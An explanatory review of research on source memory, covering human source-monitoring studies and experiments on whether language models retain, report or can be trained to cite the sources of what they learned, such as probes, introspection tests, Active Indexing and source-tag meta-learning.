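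Law's result could be a failure of memory. Nadarevic and colleagues addressed this by giving people the source when they judged the claims. People believed claims from credible sources more, but repetition raised belief by about as much for dubious sources as for credible ones. Unkelbach and Greifeneder found the same pattern when they gave people advice from fictitious advisers and told them how often each adviser was right, for example 50%, 60% or 70% of the time. Familiarity with a statement still affected people's judgments, so they weren't relying only on the advice.

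Paying attention to truth at the first encounter does remove the effect. *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust across contexts of low and high advertising exposure* (2025) found no illusory truth effect when people focused on accuracy as they first read the statements. Ye and colleagues also conclude that the first exposure matters most. They note that labeling a claim "disputed" had little effect in one set of experiments, whereas labeling it "false" eliminated the effect of repetition. A source label leaves readers to work out what the source implies, which many apparently fail to do.

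### Confidence in the wrong source

People can be confident about a source and wrong. Nuest cites several studies in which misled people answered quickly and gave high confidence ratings, which ruled out the suggestion by critics of the early eyewitness research that such people were merely guessing. The source monitoring framework can explain this confidence. If vivid detail makes a person attribute a memory to something they saw, it will probably also make them confident in that attribution. Someone who clearly pictured a screwdriver while reading about it will then be sure, wrongly, that they saw one.

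Confidence in source judgements can still be useful when people are highly confident in their errors. A witness who is even more confident in their right answers is overconfident, but their confidence has some resolution, meaning that it helps separate right answers from wrong ones. To measure resolution, researchers need confidence ratings for both right and wrong source judgements from the same people. High ratings on errors alone show only that a confident statement such as "I saw it myself" does little to rule out a mistake.

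Confidence in a fact also differs from confidence in its source. A person can be rightly sure that a bridge has closed but wrong about having heard it on the radio. In Law's experiment, by contrast, people who had forgotten the source became too willing to believe the claim itself.

### Languages that require a source

Some languages require speakers to indicate how they know something, a feature linguists call evidentiality. A Turkish speaker describing a past event normally chooses between the verb ending *-di*, for something they witnessed, and *-miş*, for something they heard about or inferred. Turkish speakers therefore have to make a rough source judgement many times a day, so one might expect them to be better at remembering sources.

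The evidence for this is weak. In 2007, Anna Papafragou and colleagues reported that children learning Korean, which also has evidential endings, reasoned about sources about as well as children learning English. In 2013, Tosun, Vaid and Geraci found that Turkish speakers remembered statements in the second-hand form less well than those in the first-hand form, while English speakers remembered both kinds about equally well. One explanation is that the second-hand ending marks information as less reliable, so people pay less attention to it. The ending also separates only broad types of evidence, so a listener can learn from it that the speaker didn't see the bridge close, but not whether the news came from an engineer or a prankster.

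Lindsay and Johnson's result is the most encouraging of these for language models, because they reduced errors by changing only the question. But their participants had both looked at a picture and read a text, and these experiences had left different traces in memory. A similar question could help a model judge where its knowledge from training came from only if its weights keep some trace of how it learned each fact.

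## What a model retains about how it learned a fact

Ordinary training doesn't require a model to keep a trace of how it learned a fact, but it may leave one anyway. Researchers can look for this trace with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activations. They run the model on many texts, record its activations at one point in each text as a list of numbers h, and give each text a label, such as "learned early" or "learned late". The probe learns a list of weights w and a constant b, so that the score w · h + b is positive for one label and negative for the other. If the probe also labels new texts correctly, the activations contain the information in an easily readable form, though the model itself may never use it.

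### A trace of training order

Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in Memory*, used probes to test whether a model retains when it learned something. They replaced the names of 16,000 famous people with meaningless codes so the model couldn't draw on what it already knew about them. They split the people into six groups and trained Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model from Meta, on one group at a time, making five passes through each. The training text was short questions and answers about, for example, when someone was born or what they did. They then asked a question about each code that the model hadn't seen in training, such as what the code meant, and recorded the model's activations.

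When the researchers averaged the activations for each group and projected the averages onto a suitable plane, the six points fell on a nearly straight line in the order of training. Four separately trained models gave roughly parallel lines, though each had learned different codes. A probe could tell people in the first group from people in the last with over 90% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers tested the probe on people they had left out of its training, so it couldn't have memorised who was in which group. Neighbouring groups were harder to separate. With more natural codes, such as "prickly cyan mouse", accuracy for the first and last groups was about 80%.

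The model could also learn to report this information itself. Krasheninnikov and colleagues took a model that had learned two groups one after the other and trained it to say which stage a code came from. It answered correctly for 79.8% of the codes left out of this training. They did not show that a model could do this without the extra training, or that it would use the information in ordinary tasks.

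The result doesn't seem to arise mainly because the model responds more strongly or more confidently to what it learned last. To test that explanation in models trained in two stages, the researchers selected examples so that the two groups matched on six measures of the activations, including their size, and separately on seven measures of the model's output, including its confidence. At all but two of the last ten token positions, the probes did about as well as probes trained on equally small random samples. Broader measures of confidence, taken from text the model went on to generate, accounted for only a few percentage points. The researchers also conclude that differences in loss, which measures how badly the model predicts a text, don't explain the result, and they don't know what does.

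### How recent and how often

The trace mostly reflects how recently the model was trained on the material. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained the model on one of the earlier groups again, that group moved to the "most recent" end of the line, so the trace can't be a record of first exposure. Repetition also affects the trace, since training on one group for 15 passes instead of five moved it further towards the recent end.

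Recency is only part of the explanation, though. The researchers gave the six-stage model 30 more passes through all the groups mixed together, after which it had seen every group equally recently. Probe accuracy for the first and last groups fell to about 63% but stayed above chance. Perhaps the difference persisted because it did not hurt the model's performance.

In another experiment, the researchers included every person in both of two stages but asked different questions about them in each, such as their birth date in the first and their occupation in the second. Probes could identify the stage in which a particular question had appeared only about 60% of the time, and after mixed training they couldn't do it at all. The model retained a trace of when it last learned about a person but hardly any of when it was trained on a particular statement about them, which is far from remembering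 a document.

Recency is evidence of reliability only when the two are correlated. Suppose a developer trained a model first on the handbook from the earlier example and then on the less reliable forum. The model could use recency to guess the source of a fact. If it guessed right 80% of the time and adjusted its confidence perfectly for its error rate, it would get 36% of the improvement in Brier score that perfect source memory would bring. At 63% accuracy it would get only 7%. Developers normally mix their sources during pretraining, so recency usually wouldn't provide even this limited clue to the source.

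### Familiar and unfamiliar names

The trace of training order may be related to a simpler signal that researchers had already found. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked Google's small Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted something as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many separate signals, only a few of which are active at a time. Some signals were active almost only for known names, such as "Yellow Submarine", and others almost only for unknown ones, such as "Turquoise Submarine".

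These signals affect what the model does. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the "unknown" signal in the smaller model, it refused to answer nearly every question. When they strengthened the "known" signal, it invented facts about a player who didn't exist. This kind of self-knowledge directly affects hallucination and involves no memory of a source. However, the signals track whether the model recognises a name rather than whether it has learned a particular fact, so a model that recognises a famous researcher's name may credit them with someone else's paper.

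Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that the direction separating people their model had seen from people it hadn't seen also ordered the six groups by when the model was trained on them. They suggest that familiarity may be a coarse measure of the same trace, or that both may reflect some notion of confidence. If both reflect confidence, the trace would add little to calibration.

### Facts that a model has stored but can't recall

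A model that can't name a source may still have stored something about it. There is good evidence that models store facts they can't reliably recall. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. The study counted a fact as stored if the model could usually supply it after reading the original passage up to the point where the fact appeared. It counted the fact as known only if the model could usually answer each of four differently worded questions about it, two of which swapped what was given and what was asked for. For example, a model might be able to name the Boardwalk club as the place where Oasis played its first gig, but be unable to name Oasis when asked which band played its first gig there.

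OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts, but without reasoning first they failed to recall 25–33%. Reasoning before answering recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had stored but couldn't recall directly. Models were worse at answering reversed questions than direct ones, but no worse at recognising the right answers to reversed questions in a list. *The Future of Facts* (2026) traces recognition and recall through training and shows that they develop separately.

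Calderon and colleagues conclude that recall depends closely on the conditions in which the model learned the fact. The weights therefore preserve some connection between a fact and the text around it, which is closer to source memory than a sense of recency is. But in the experiment, the researchers supplied the passage and the model produced the fact, whereas source memory requires the model to start from the fact and produce the passage, or at least its title. This resembles a reversed question, the kind models find hardest. A model might find it easier to pick the source from a short list, and a test that asks only for a title could miss this ability.

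### Asking a model where its answer came from

A user can't attach a probe to a chatbot, so they have to ask it how it knows something. The answer is useful only if it depends on what happened inside the model. The most direct tests of this involve a simple choice between the context and the weights. In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) gave four open models a one-sentence document and a question such as what the capital of France is. If the document named Tokyo, the models answered "Tokyo" and reported using the document. If it was a sentence about snow, they answered "Paris" and reported using their own knowledge.

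As a model reads and writes, it stores intermediate results for each token and uses them to process later ones. Afendulev and colleagues edited this store after models had answered a question but before asking them about the source. Replacing or removing the document in the store never changed the models' reports, even though they could quote the replacement. The researchers then copied the stored results for the question and answer between two runs that had the same question and answer but different documents. Every report changed to match the run the results came from. The models were therefore relying on a trace left by answering, rather than simply rereading the document or judging whether the answer sounded familiar.

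This is encouraging, but the trace may show only that a document supported the answer, not that the model used it. When a document correctly named Paris, the models reported using it, though they would have answered "Paris" without it. Some evidence does link the trace to use. When the researchers changed the same internal signal while the model was answering, 51–85% of answers switched from one source to the other. But they counted only runs in which the model had initially given the expected answer and report, so the experiment doesn't show how often such reports are right. The false citations in *Cited but Unused* are another reason for caution.

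External detectors of memory use also have mixed results. The detector in *The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026) scored 0.84–0.97 on one collection of book passages but 0.48–0.55 on another dataset (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

### Can models observe their own states?

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) reports the best-known evidence that models can sometimes notice their own internal states. Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, added the activation pattern for a concept such as "dust" to a Claude model's activations and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and correctly named the concept about 20% of the time, before it had written anything that could have revealed the concept. It gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection.

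Another of Lindsey's experiments tested reality monitoring. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", as the model's own reply and then asked the model about it. The model said the word was an accident. But if Lindsey had also injected the pattern for "bread" into the activations just before the reply, the model accepted the word as intended. It was apparently checking the word against its earlier internal state, which is a sensible way to tell one's own words from someone else's. Lindsey stresses that failures remain the norm and that models may make up the details they add about their experience.

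Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that such results show introspection. They used prompts to tell models that they were obsessed with some topic, but left the activations unchanged. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported this as an injected thought, and neither could reliably tell a prompt from an injection when given both as options. The models may have noticed only that something was unusual. Lederman and Mahowald similarly argue in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) that models can detect an injection without reliably identifying its content. Singh and colleagues don't define introspection as the ability to tell an injection from a prompt, but lacking that ability is a serious failure of source memory, because the models couldn't distinguish what came from the text from what came from inside.

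Singh and colleagues also re-examined an experiment in which models predicted how strongly their own activations favoured remembered facts over contradictory claims in the prompt. A simple classifier that saw only the initial representations of two names, such as "France" and "Rome", predicted this at least as well. The models might have been judging from how well known the names were, without access to their own states. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes a similar case in which a model correctly reported the setting that controls how random its output is, but another model could infer the setting equally well from the text.

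The same check would work for a model that claims to have learned something from Wikipedia. If another model can guess "Wikipedia" just as accurately from the question and answer, the claim is not evidence of source memory. Models have passed similar checks in some areas and failed them in others. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes work by Binder and colleagues, who found that a model trained to predict its own behaviour did so better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. But Song and colleagues found that models' judgements about grammar matched their own internal probabilities no better than those of other models.

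Even where the information is present, a model may be unable to report it. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) disturbed a model's activations on one of nine sentences and asked the model which one. Early in pretraining, a probe found the right sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were no better than chance. By the end of base training, the model was right 89.6% of the time, but only 37.7% when the researchers disturbed its activations a few layers later.

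All of these experiments concern activations from the current conversation. The activations from when a model read a web page in training are gone, and only their effect on the weights remains. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, come closer to studying that effect. They trained a model to make choices for 100 fictional characters, one of whom might care more about a washing machine's noise than its price. They never stated these preferences in the training text. They then asked the model how much each feature mattered to each character, and compared its answers with the preferences implied by its choices.

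Partway through training, the model's choices already followed the intended preferences closely, with a correlation of 0.82, but its descriptions matched its choices poorly, at 0.25. With further training these figures rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although the researchers never trained the model to describe itself. They suggest that the preferences had moved to earlier layers, where the parts of the model that produce descriptions could use them. This improvement appeared only in the largest Qwen3 model they tested, which has 32 billion parameters. In the 4 and 8 billion parameter versions, descriptions ended up somewhat negatively correlated with choices. A model can therefore learn to describe what it learned in training, but it could identify which document it learned from only if its weights had also kept that link.

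## Training models to name the documents they learned from

Some researchers have tried training models to link each fact to the document it came from. Their aim is internal citation, in which a model names a training document as the source of its answer without looking anything up. This approach is still unusual. According to the survey *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), 72% of methods for attributing knowledge stored in a model's weights test existing models without changing their design or training data.

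### Identifiers in invented biographies

Khalifa and colleagues tried this in 2024 with 100,000 short documents about invented people. Each document combined facts about two to four people, such as where one studied and when another was born, and no fact appeared in more than one document. Each document's identifier combined the first three letters of each person's surname, so a document about Brown, Goodwin, Austin and Johnston was labelled "bro-goo-aus-joh".

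They trained TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, on these documents with the identifiers inserted. They then trained it to answer questions about half of the documents and give the right identifier after each answer. For a question q, an answer a and an identifier c, this second stage adjusts the weights to raise:

log P(a | q) + log P(c | q, a)

The second term trains the model to choose an identifier that fits both the question and the answer. The researchers tested the model on the other half of the documents, which it had read but never practised citing. It could succeed only if it had linked each document's facts to its identifier while reading.

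Models cited poorly when the identifier appeared only once in a document, whether at the start, where Gao and colleagues put web addresses, or at the end. Khalifa and colleagues think these models linked the identifier to the whole document, whereas a question mentions only one fact from it. Repeating the identifier after every sentence worked much better. The model answered 88.8% of the questions correctly and named the right document for 47.3% of those answers. A single identifier at the end also worked reasonably well if the model learned to recite the rest of the document before giving it.

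The surnames gave the model only a weak clue, because there were just 557 of them and each appeared in roughly 500 documents. With random eight-digit identifiers, which gave no clue, the model still named the right document 39.8% of the time. It had therefore stored links between facts and documents, at least for text this simple.

To get these results, Khalifa and colleagues had to train on three versions of each document, each with the sentences in a different order. When they instead copied each fact into several other documents, the model's answers improved but its citations didn't. Well-known facts on the web are mostly repeated this way, across many pages, which helps a model learn the fact but not a source for it.

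### How Active Indexing works

Real documents are longer than these biographies, overlap with one another and rarely word a fact the way a later question does. *CitePretrain* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the conference version of the paper that tested GPT-4.1's citations, evaluates internal citation on Wikipedia articles, web pages, scientific papers and a set of invented documents. Its method, Active Indexing, has six steps.

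1. The researchers give every document a unique title to serve as its identifier. In an early trial with a small model, training with titles let it match 53.3% of scientific papers to their identifiers, compared with 2.0% for numeric codes.
2. They cut the documents into chunks, put the title at the end of each chunk and continue the model's pretraining on the result.
3. They add questions that go from source to fact. A language model picks out people, places and other important items in a document and writes questions that name the title, such as when the White House was built according to the article "White House".
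4. They add questions that go from fact to source. A search finds related passages in two to four documents, and a language model writes a question that draws on several of them, with an answer that gives a title after each claim.
5. They train the model on a few thousand ordinary questions whose answers include citations.
6. When the model later cites something, software blocks any token that wouldn't continue a real title from the collection.

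The generated questions and answers came to 2.75 billion tokens, about seven times the 390 million in the original documents. The table gives Qwen-2.5-7B's citation precision, the percentage of its citations that were right. For papers and invented documents, a citation was right only if it named the one document the question came from. For the other two sets, it had to name a document that supported the claim.

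| Training | Wikipedia | Web pages | Scientific papers | Invented documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citation practice only | 20.0 | 5.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Titles added to documents | 24.1 | 8.9 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Source-to-fact questions | 26.7 | 18.6 | 23.6 | 12.6 |
| Fact-to-source questions | 31.4 | 28.0 | 30.8 | 21.6 |
| Both kinds of question | 30.9 | 29.3 | 32.6 | 24.4 |
| GPT-4.1, no extra training | 23.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | not tested |

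Adding titles helped very little on papers and invented documents. Most of the improvement came from questions that required the model to name a source. GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, answered the scientific questions far more accurately than Qwen did after Active Indexing (93.0 against 66.6), but its citations were far worse. The citation comparison favours Qwen, though, because GPT-4.1 was not trained on this collection's titles and Huang and colleagues couldn't restrict its output to them.

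Larger models cited better after the same training, but most of their citations were still wrong. The best result on papers was 39.3, from Llama-3.1-8B, which also scored 36.2 on invented documents. The scoring is a little too strict. Huang and colleagues checked one of their models on the invented documents and found that 7% of its answers cited a document that supported the answer but wasn't the expected one.

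### Memorising a title and being able to use it

Repetition helped a model memorise titles but not cite them. Huang and colleagues gave one model extra passes through the invented documents, with each title at the end of its document. When shown a full document, the model then picked the right title 74.6% of the time, up from 27.0%. When given only a question and its own answer, it picked the right title 6.0% of the time, down from 7.8%. With Active Indexing, the figures were 95.2% when it was shown the full document and 54.2% when it was given only the question and answer.

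This fits Calderon and colleagues' finding that recall depends closely on how a model learned a fact. A model trained only on documents with titles at the end has learned to predict a title from the whole text, but to answer a user's question it must recall the title from one fact. Paraphrasing the documents helped less than Active Indexing, so varied wording isn't enough without training in using the titles.

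A model might also guess a title from the subject of the question, as models do with Wikipedia. Huang and colleagues tested this by ranking all 6,822 titles by how close in meaning each was to a question and its answer. The right title ranked 208th on average, and for more than 90% of questions at least one wrong title was closer. They then sorted the questions into four groups by how easy the right title was to guess. Citation precision was 55.9 in the easiest group and 40.0 in the hardest, where the right title ranked 761st on average. The model evidently used the titles' meaning when it could, but most of its success must have come from something else. A stricter test would be to train a second model to guess titles without reading the documents.

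Even a model that isn't guessing may have learned only which document supports an answer, not where it got the answer. Before training on the scientific papers, Qwen scored 65.9 for accuracy on questions about them. Active Indexing raised accuracy by less than a point, while citation precision rose from 0.6 to 32.6. For many of these questions, the training seems to have taught the model a reference for something it could already answer. It may have learned the answer from the same paper during its original pretraining, learned it from another source or worked it out.

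The invented documents are a cleaner test because the model couldn't have learned their contents anywhere else. But a model that hadn't read them still got 24.2% of the questions right, compared with 31.9% after Active Indexing, so it could apparently guess many of the answers. Researchers could test whether a citation is faithful, meaning that the answer depended on the cited document, by leaving that document out of training and checking whether the model still gives the same answer.

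The scores on Wikipedia and web pages can't settle this, because Huang and colleagues used a language model to check whether each cited document supported the claim. *Cited but Unused* tested such checks on systems that retrieve documents. The checks were no better than chance at telling whether a claim came from the documents or the model's memory, because a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer.

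### Whether citing improves the answers

Models trained to cite also answered more questions correctly, but citing may not be the reason. In Khalifa and colleagues' experiment, repeating the document identifiers raised answer accuracy from 80.9% to 88.8%. They suggest this happened because the repetition tied the model more closely to its training data. However, random identifiers raised accuracy further, to 95.9%, while making citations worse.

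Active Indexing also presents each fact in many new forms, which could explain its better answers even if the titles had no effect. *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* reports that models absorb far more from documents when they train on study material they generated themselves, though that method doesn't teach them sources. On the invented documents, adding titles alone raised Qwen's accuracy only from 24.2 to 24.8, and the increase to 31.9 came with the generated questions. A fair test would compare Active Indexing with a model trained on the same restated facts without the titles.

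### Combining memory with search

In external citation, the model names a document it retrieved while answering. Huang and colleagues compared this with internal citation on the invented documents, using good search results and then poor ones, which came mostly from simple keyword matching. They also tried two ways of combining search with memory. In one, the model used memory only if it judged the retrieved documents insufficient. In the other, it was trained to use both at once.

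| Source of the answer | Accuracy with good search | Accuracy with poor search |
|---|---|---|
| Memory only | 31.9 | 31.9 |
| Search only | 62.2 | 19.8 |
| Search first, then memory if needed | 62.5 | 32.9 |
| Both at once | 59.2 | 36.1 |
| Ideal choice between memory and search | 70.5 | 41.8 |

When search worked well, adding memory hardly helped, although memory alone was right and search alone was wrong on 8.3% of the questions. The search-first system got only 6.0% of those questions right, because it rarely detected when the documents were unhelpful. Using both sources at once got 51.8% of them right, but led to more mistakes on questions that search alone had answered correctly. To combine the two sources well, a model needs some ability to judge which one to trust, and these models could do this only roughly.

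Once training is over, internal citation takes less computation than search. Huang and colleagues estimate that the search method needs about 130 times as many input tokens per question. Internal citation can also work where search is unavailable.

*Cited but Unused* estimates that between 1.2% and 15.7% of citable claims in retrieval systems came from the model's memory, depending on the model. Most came from the retrieved text, so external citations are more faithful than Khalifa and colleagues' case for internal ones might suggest. There is no comparable estimate for Active Indexing.

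### Limits of the method

These models can't invent a reference, because software blocks every title that isn't in the collection. This is useful, but it isn't evidence about the models' honesty. A wrong reference to a real document may be harder to catch than an invented one, because a quick search will show that the document exists. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, a model sensibly explained why online communities fall apart as they grow, but cited a page about the far right in Canada for several of its points.

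The restriction can also hide cases where the model can't identify a source. Once the model begins a citation, it has to finish with a real title, even if none fits. Developers could add a "source unknown" entry to the list and train the model to use it, so readers could see when a source is missing.

Another problem is that most well-known facts have no single source. Khalifa and colleagues avoided this by putting each fact in one document, and Huang and colleagues accepted only one document for each question about a paper or an invented text. A web-trained model's data will include thousands of pages stating that Paris is the capital of France. The model could cite any of them, but a reader couldn't tell from one title how many independent sources agreed, which is what should affect confidence.

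Generating the extra text could also be expensive, because developers now pretrain models on trillions of tokens and would have to generate seven times as much again. Huang and colleagues found that citations were still improving when the generated text reached 16 times the original, so seven times may not be enough. Khalifa and colleagues suggest labelling only sources known to be reliable, such as Wikipedia. That would be much cheaper, but a model that could cite only Wikipedia might cite it for things learned from an unlabelled forum.

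The generated text can also contain mistakes, which training then ties to a named source. One sample answer from Huang and colleagues, about the director Jack Arnold, cites a Wikipedia article for the claim that the series *Alias Smith and Jones* aired in the 1950s, though it first aired in 1971. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that made-up details may get into the training data and suggest better filtering.

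Finally, the extra training can damage what the model already knew. After Active Indexing on the invented documents alone, Qwen's score on TriviaQA, a general knowledge test, fell from 56.0 to 50.5. Training on the same documents without titles lowered it to 50.8, so the titles didn't cause the drop. Mixing in more varied text would probably help.

### Naming a collection instead of a document

Citing the wrong document doesn't always hurt calibration. In the handbook and forum example, misattributing one claim in four removed the whole benefit of source memory, but only because the two sources differed in reliability. A model that credits a fact to the wrong physics paper can still give it the confidence appropriate to a physics paper, so identifying the kind of source may be enough for calibration.

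*DebugLM* (Mo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained models to name only the dataset behind a response. It gave each of five datasets its own tag and trained two 8-billion-parameter models to add the right tag whenever the prompt began with a special marker. The models chose the right tag about 96% of the time on questions they hadn't trained on.

A model could do this well without any source memory, because the datasets covered very different subjects, such as invented authors, medical advice and common misconceptions. A separate classifier with only 1 billion parameters did slightly better, at about 98%. Mo and colleagues argue that their models did more than recognise a style. When they converted two of the datasets to multiple-choice questions with single-letter responses, their models still chose the right tags, while the outside methods failed. But their models could still see the question,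 which would usually reveal the subject.

They also gave each of 199 invented authors a separate tag, and their models still outperformed the outside methods. In another test, each question needed facts from two sources that the model had learned separately. For over 99% of these questions, both correct tags appeared somewhere in the models' ten attempts, which the researchers counted as a success even if wrong tags appeared too.

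When a developer put a dataset's tag in the prompt, Mo and colleagues' models also refused nearly all questions related to that dataset and almost none of the others. Ahdritz and Kleiman's models mostly failed to use the source labels they were given. However, Mo and colleagues had trained their models specifically to refuse, and the models could again have done so just by recognising the subject of the question.

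Neither result shows that tags would improve calibration. A test of that would need two sources that cover the same subjects with different accuracy, like the handbook and the forum, so that a model couldn't tell them apart by topic. *Prototype Language Models* (Ley, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) changes the model's architecture instead of training it to name sources. The model forms each prediction partly from components linked to groups of similar training passages, which makes its outputs easier to trace.

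### Confidence, abstention and quotation

Neither Khalifa and colleagues nor Huang and colleagues measured calibration or abstention. Their results show that models can learn to name sources, but not that they become better at judging what they know. In Huang and colleagues' search-first system, the model could decline to answer from the retrieved documents, but this only passed the question to another system.

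A model trained with Active Indexing gives every title a probability, and for 88.4% of the questions about invented documents, the right title was among its top ten. It would have been quite easy to test whether answers were more often right when one title clearly stood out. If they were, the title probability would be a useful sign of when to trust the model. It would also need to predict correct answers better than the model's ordinary confidence in its answer, because both might only reflect how familiar the subject was.

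The closest evidence on abstention comes from Quote-Tuning, a method that trains models to quote their sources word for word without naming them. In *Verifiable by Design*, Zhang, Marone and colleagues (2024) had a model write several answers to each question and scored each by the percentage of its 25-character strings that appear in Wikipedia. They then paired answers of similar length and trained the model to prefer the one in each pair that quoted more.

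Quote-Tuning raised the quotation score of Llama-2-7B-chat from 34.9 to 54.5 on similar questions. When asked who had won the most NBA Most Valuable Player awards, the original model wrongly named LeBron James and gave a number of championships instead of awards. After Quote-Tuning, it correctly answered Kareem Abdul-Jabbar, with six, mostly in Wikipedia's words. In a separate experiment on continuing Wikipedia passages, the method raised the base model's score from 25.7 to 59.2.

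A reader can quickly check a quotation with an outside index, even if the model cannot identify its source. But the score counts both short and long matches, so an answer could score well by joining genuine fragments into a claim that no article makes. Zhang and colleagues say future work should reward longer quotations.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the model on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. The share of answers that were both truthful and informative rose from 46.6% to 51.5%, while the share that were informative fell from 92.0% to 89.5%. They interpret the fall as the model declining to answer more often. Declining more often can't explain the whole improvement, since a refusal isn't informative. But the training rewarded only quotation, so the model may have become more cautious without detecting which of its answers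 lacked a source.

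## Whether training can teach a model which sources to trust

A model might benefit from source labels during training even if it can't name any sources afterwards, like the learner that set its confidence by the source and then forgot the source. This could happen if a label changed how much the model learned from the text beside it.

### Two random tags

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) showed in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* that training can teach a model which sources to trust. They gave 4,000 famous people meaningless code names, as some of the same researchers later did in *Fresh in Memory*, and trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, on two kinds of short document. Some were questions and answers about a code name, for example saying that "xyz" was a queen. Others were definitions that matched a code name to a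 person, such as "xyz Cleopatra". Each definition began with one of two tags, random six-character strings that stood in for two sources.

The experiment went as follows.

1. In the first stage, definitions with one tag always agreed with the questions and answers, while definitions with the other tag always disagreed. For example, a definition might match "abc" to Socrates although the answers said that abc lived in the UK.
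2. In the second stage, the model trained only on definitions of new people, some with each tag. There were no questions or answers to check them against, so the tag was the only clue to whether they were right. In fact they were all right.
3. The researchers then asked the model questions about the new people.

The model answered more questions correctly about people whose definitions had the previously reliable tag. The researchers call the difference small but significant, and it held over 20 repetitions with new tags and code names. It was considerably larger when they asked for the name behind a code. The model had predicted both kinds of definition equally well during training, so it was better at using the definitions with the reliable tag, not just at memorising them.

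Meta-learning means learning how to learn. The researchers call this case implicit because nobody designed the training to produce it. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) also credits Berglund and colleagues with the finding and explains it as the model inferring how reliable each source is.

The effect first became noticeable in models with 1 billion parameters and grew with size, partly because the task requires knowing facts such as where Socrates lived. It also required the person's name to come last in the definition, which fits the difficulty models have with reversed questions. When the tags were unrelated to accuracy in the first stage, the model ignored them, and the gap widened as the tags became more informative.

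In the second stage, the researchers gave some definitions a third tag that the model had never seen. When asked for the name behind a code, the model did better on these definitions than on those with the reliable tag, a result that remains unexplained. The first stage may have taught the model to discount a bad source more than to trust a good one. But when the researchers trained on both stages' data together, the model did better with the reliable tag than with the new one.

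### How a tag could change learning

Krasheninnikov and colleagues offer two explanations, which could both be true. One concerns gradients. A gradient is the direction in which a training example pushes the model's weights. If a definition and a question about the same person push in similar directions, learning the definition also improves the answer. The researchers measured this with cosine similarity, where g₁ is the gradient from the definition and g₂ the gradient from the question:

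g₁ · g₂ / (|g₁| |g₂|)

This is 1 if the two push in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. After the first stage, definitions tagged reliable were more closely aligned with their questions than definitions tagged unreliable, even for people the model hadn't yet trained on. So the first stage had changed what the model would learn from the second.

It isn't clear what causes the alignment. Training usually updates the weights after each small batch of examples, and other researchers have argued that this favours solutions where the gradients of different batches agree. The effect weakened with larger batches and practically disappeared when the model processed all the data before each update, which is consistent with that explanation. But larger batches also made the model worse at everything, so the test is inconclusive.

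The other explanation is selective retrieval. The model may store definitions with the two tags slightly differently, then learn to retrieve only the reliable ones. If it did this by recalling the tag, a probe should be able to detect the tag in its activations when it answers a question. In the standard word order, probes couldn't detect which tag a definition had carried, or even whether there had been a definition. They could when the code name came before the tag. The researchers still think some form of selective retrieval is plausible, but the model probably doesn't recall the tag when it answers.

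The tag could therefore improve the model's answers without helping it say where they came from.

### Learning trust from agreement

In the tag experiment, the model learned which source to trust from the questions and answers. On the web, it would have to rely mostly on whether sources agree. *Formality is Favored* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024) tested this by training LLaMA-2-7B on biographies of 1,000 invented people. Two groups of invented newspapers always contradicted each other about these people, and each newspaper's biographies began with "According to" and its name. For some people, further biographies with no named source supported one group's version or the other's. For the rest, there was only one biography from each group, so the model had no direct evidence about which was right.

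When the extra biographies backed both groups equally, the model showed almost no preference between the groups' claims about people without extra biographies. When they mostly backed one group, the model gave more probability to that group's claims about those people, and the preference grew with the imbalance. The model also learned to trust a newspaper more or less depending on whether the volume number was above 1,000. This is the closest of these experiments to varying a source's reliability and then testing what a model believes, although it further trained an existing model rather than pretraining one.

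Models also favour some styles of text without being trained to. Without any extra biographies, LLaMA-2-7B favoured facts written in a newspaper style over contradictory facts written like a novel 63.9% of the time, and correctly spelled text over misspelled text 59.5% of the time. Li and colleagues suspect that it learned the newspaper preference in pretraining, because news reports agree with other text more often than novels do. In support of this, the preference disappeared when they added biographies that agreed with both styles equally often, and reversed when the added biographies agreed with the novel style nine times out of ten.

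However, sources may agree only because they copied one another, and the extra biographies in this experiment repeated the same facts. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that a model could learn to trust widespread conspiracy theories in this way.

Without source labels, training does little to weed out errors that follow a pattern. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained models from scratch on maths problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The main measure was the correct solution's share of the probability:

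P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(each possible wrong solution))

A model that only matched the frequencies in its training data would score 50%. A model with 86 million parameters scored 59.0% when the errors were random. When the errors all came from one false rule for each type of problem, it scored 48.8%, slightly below 50% because the wrong solutions were shorter. Models with up to 3 billion parameters gave similar results. The truth did have a slight advantage over one other false rule, so it isn't certain which kinds of error will persist.

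Krestnikov used this measure because comparing the correct answer with one wrong answer exaggerates a model's preference for truth. If half the answers in the training data are correct and the rest are split evenly among ten errors, a model that only matches frequencies gives the truth 50% probability and each error 5%, so it appears to favor the truth ten to one.

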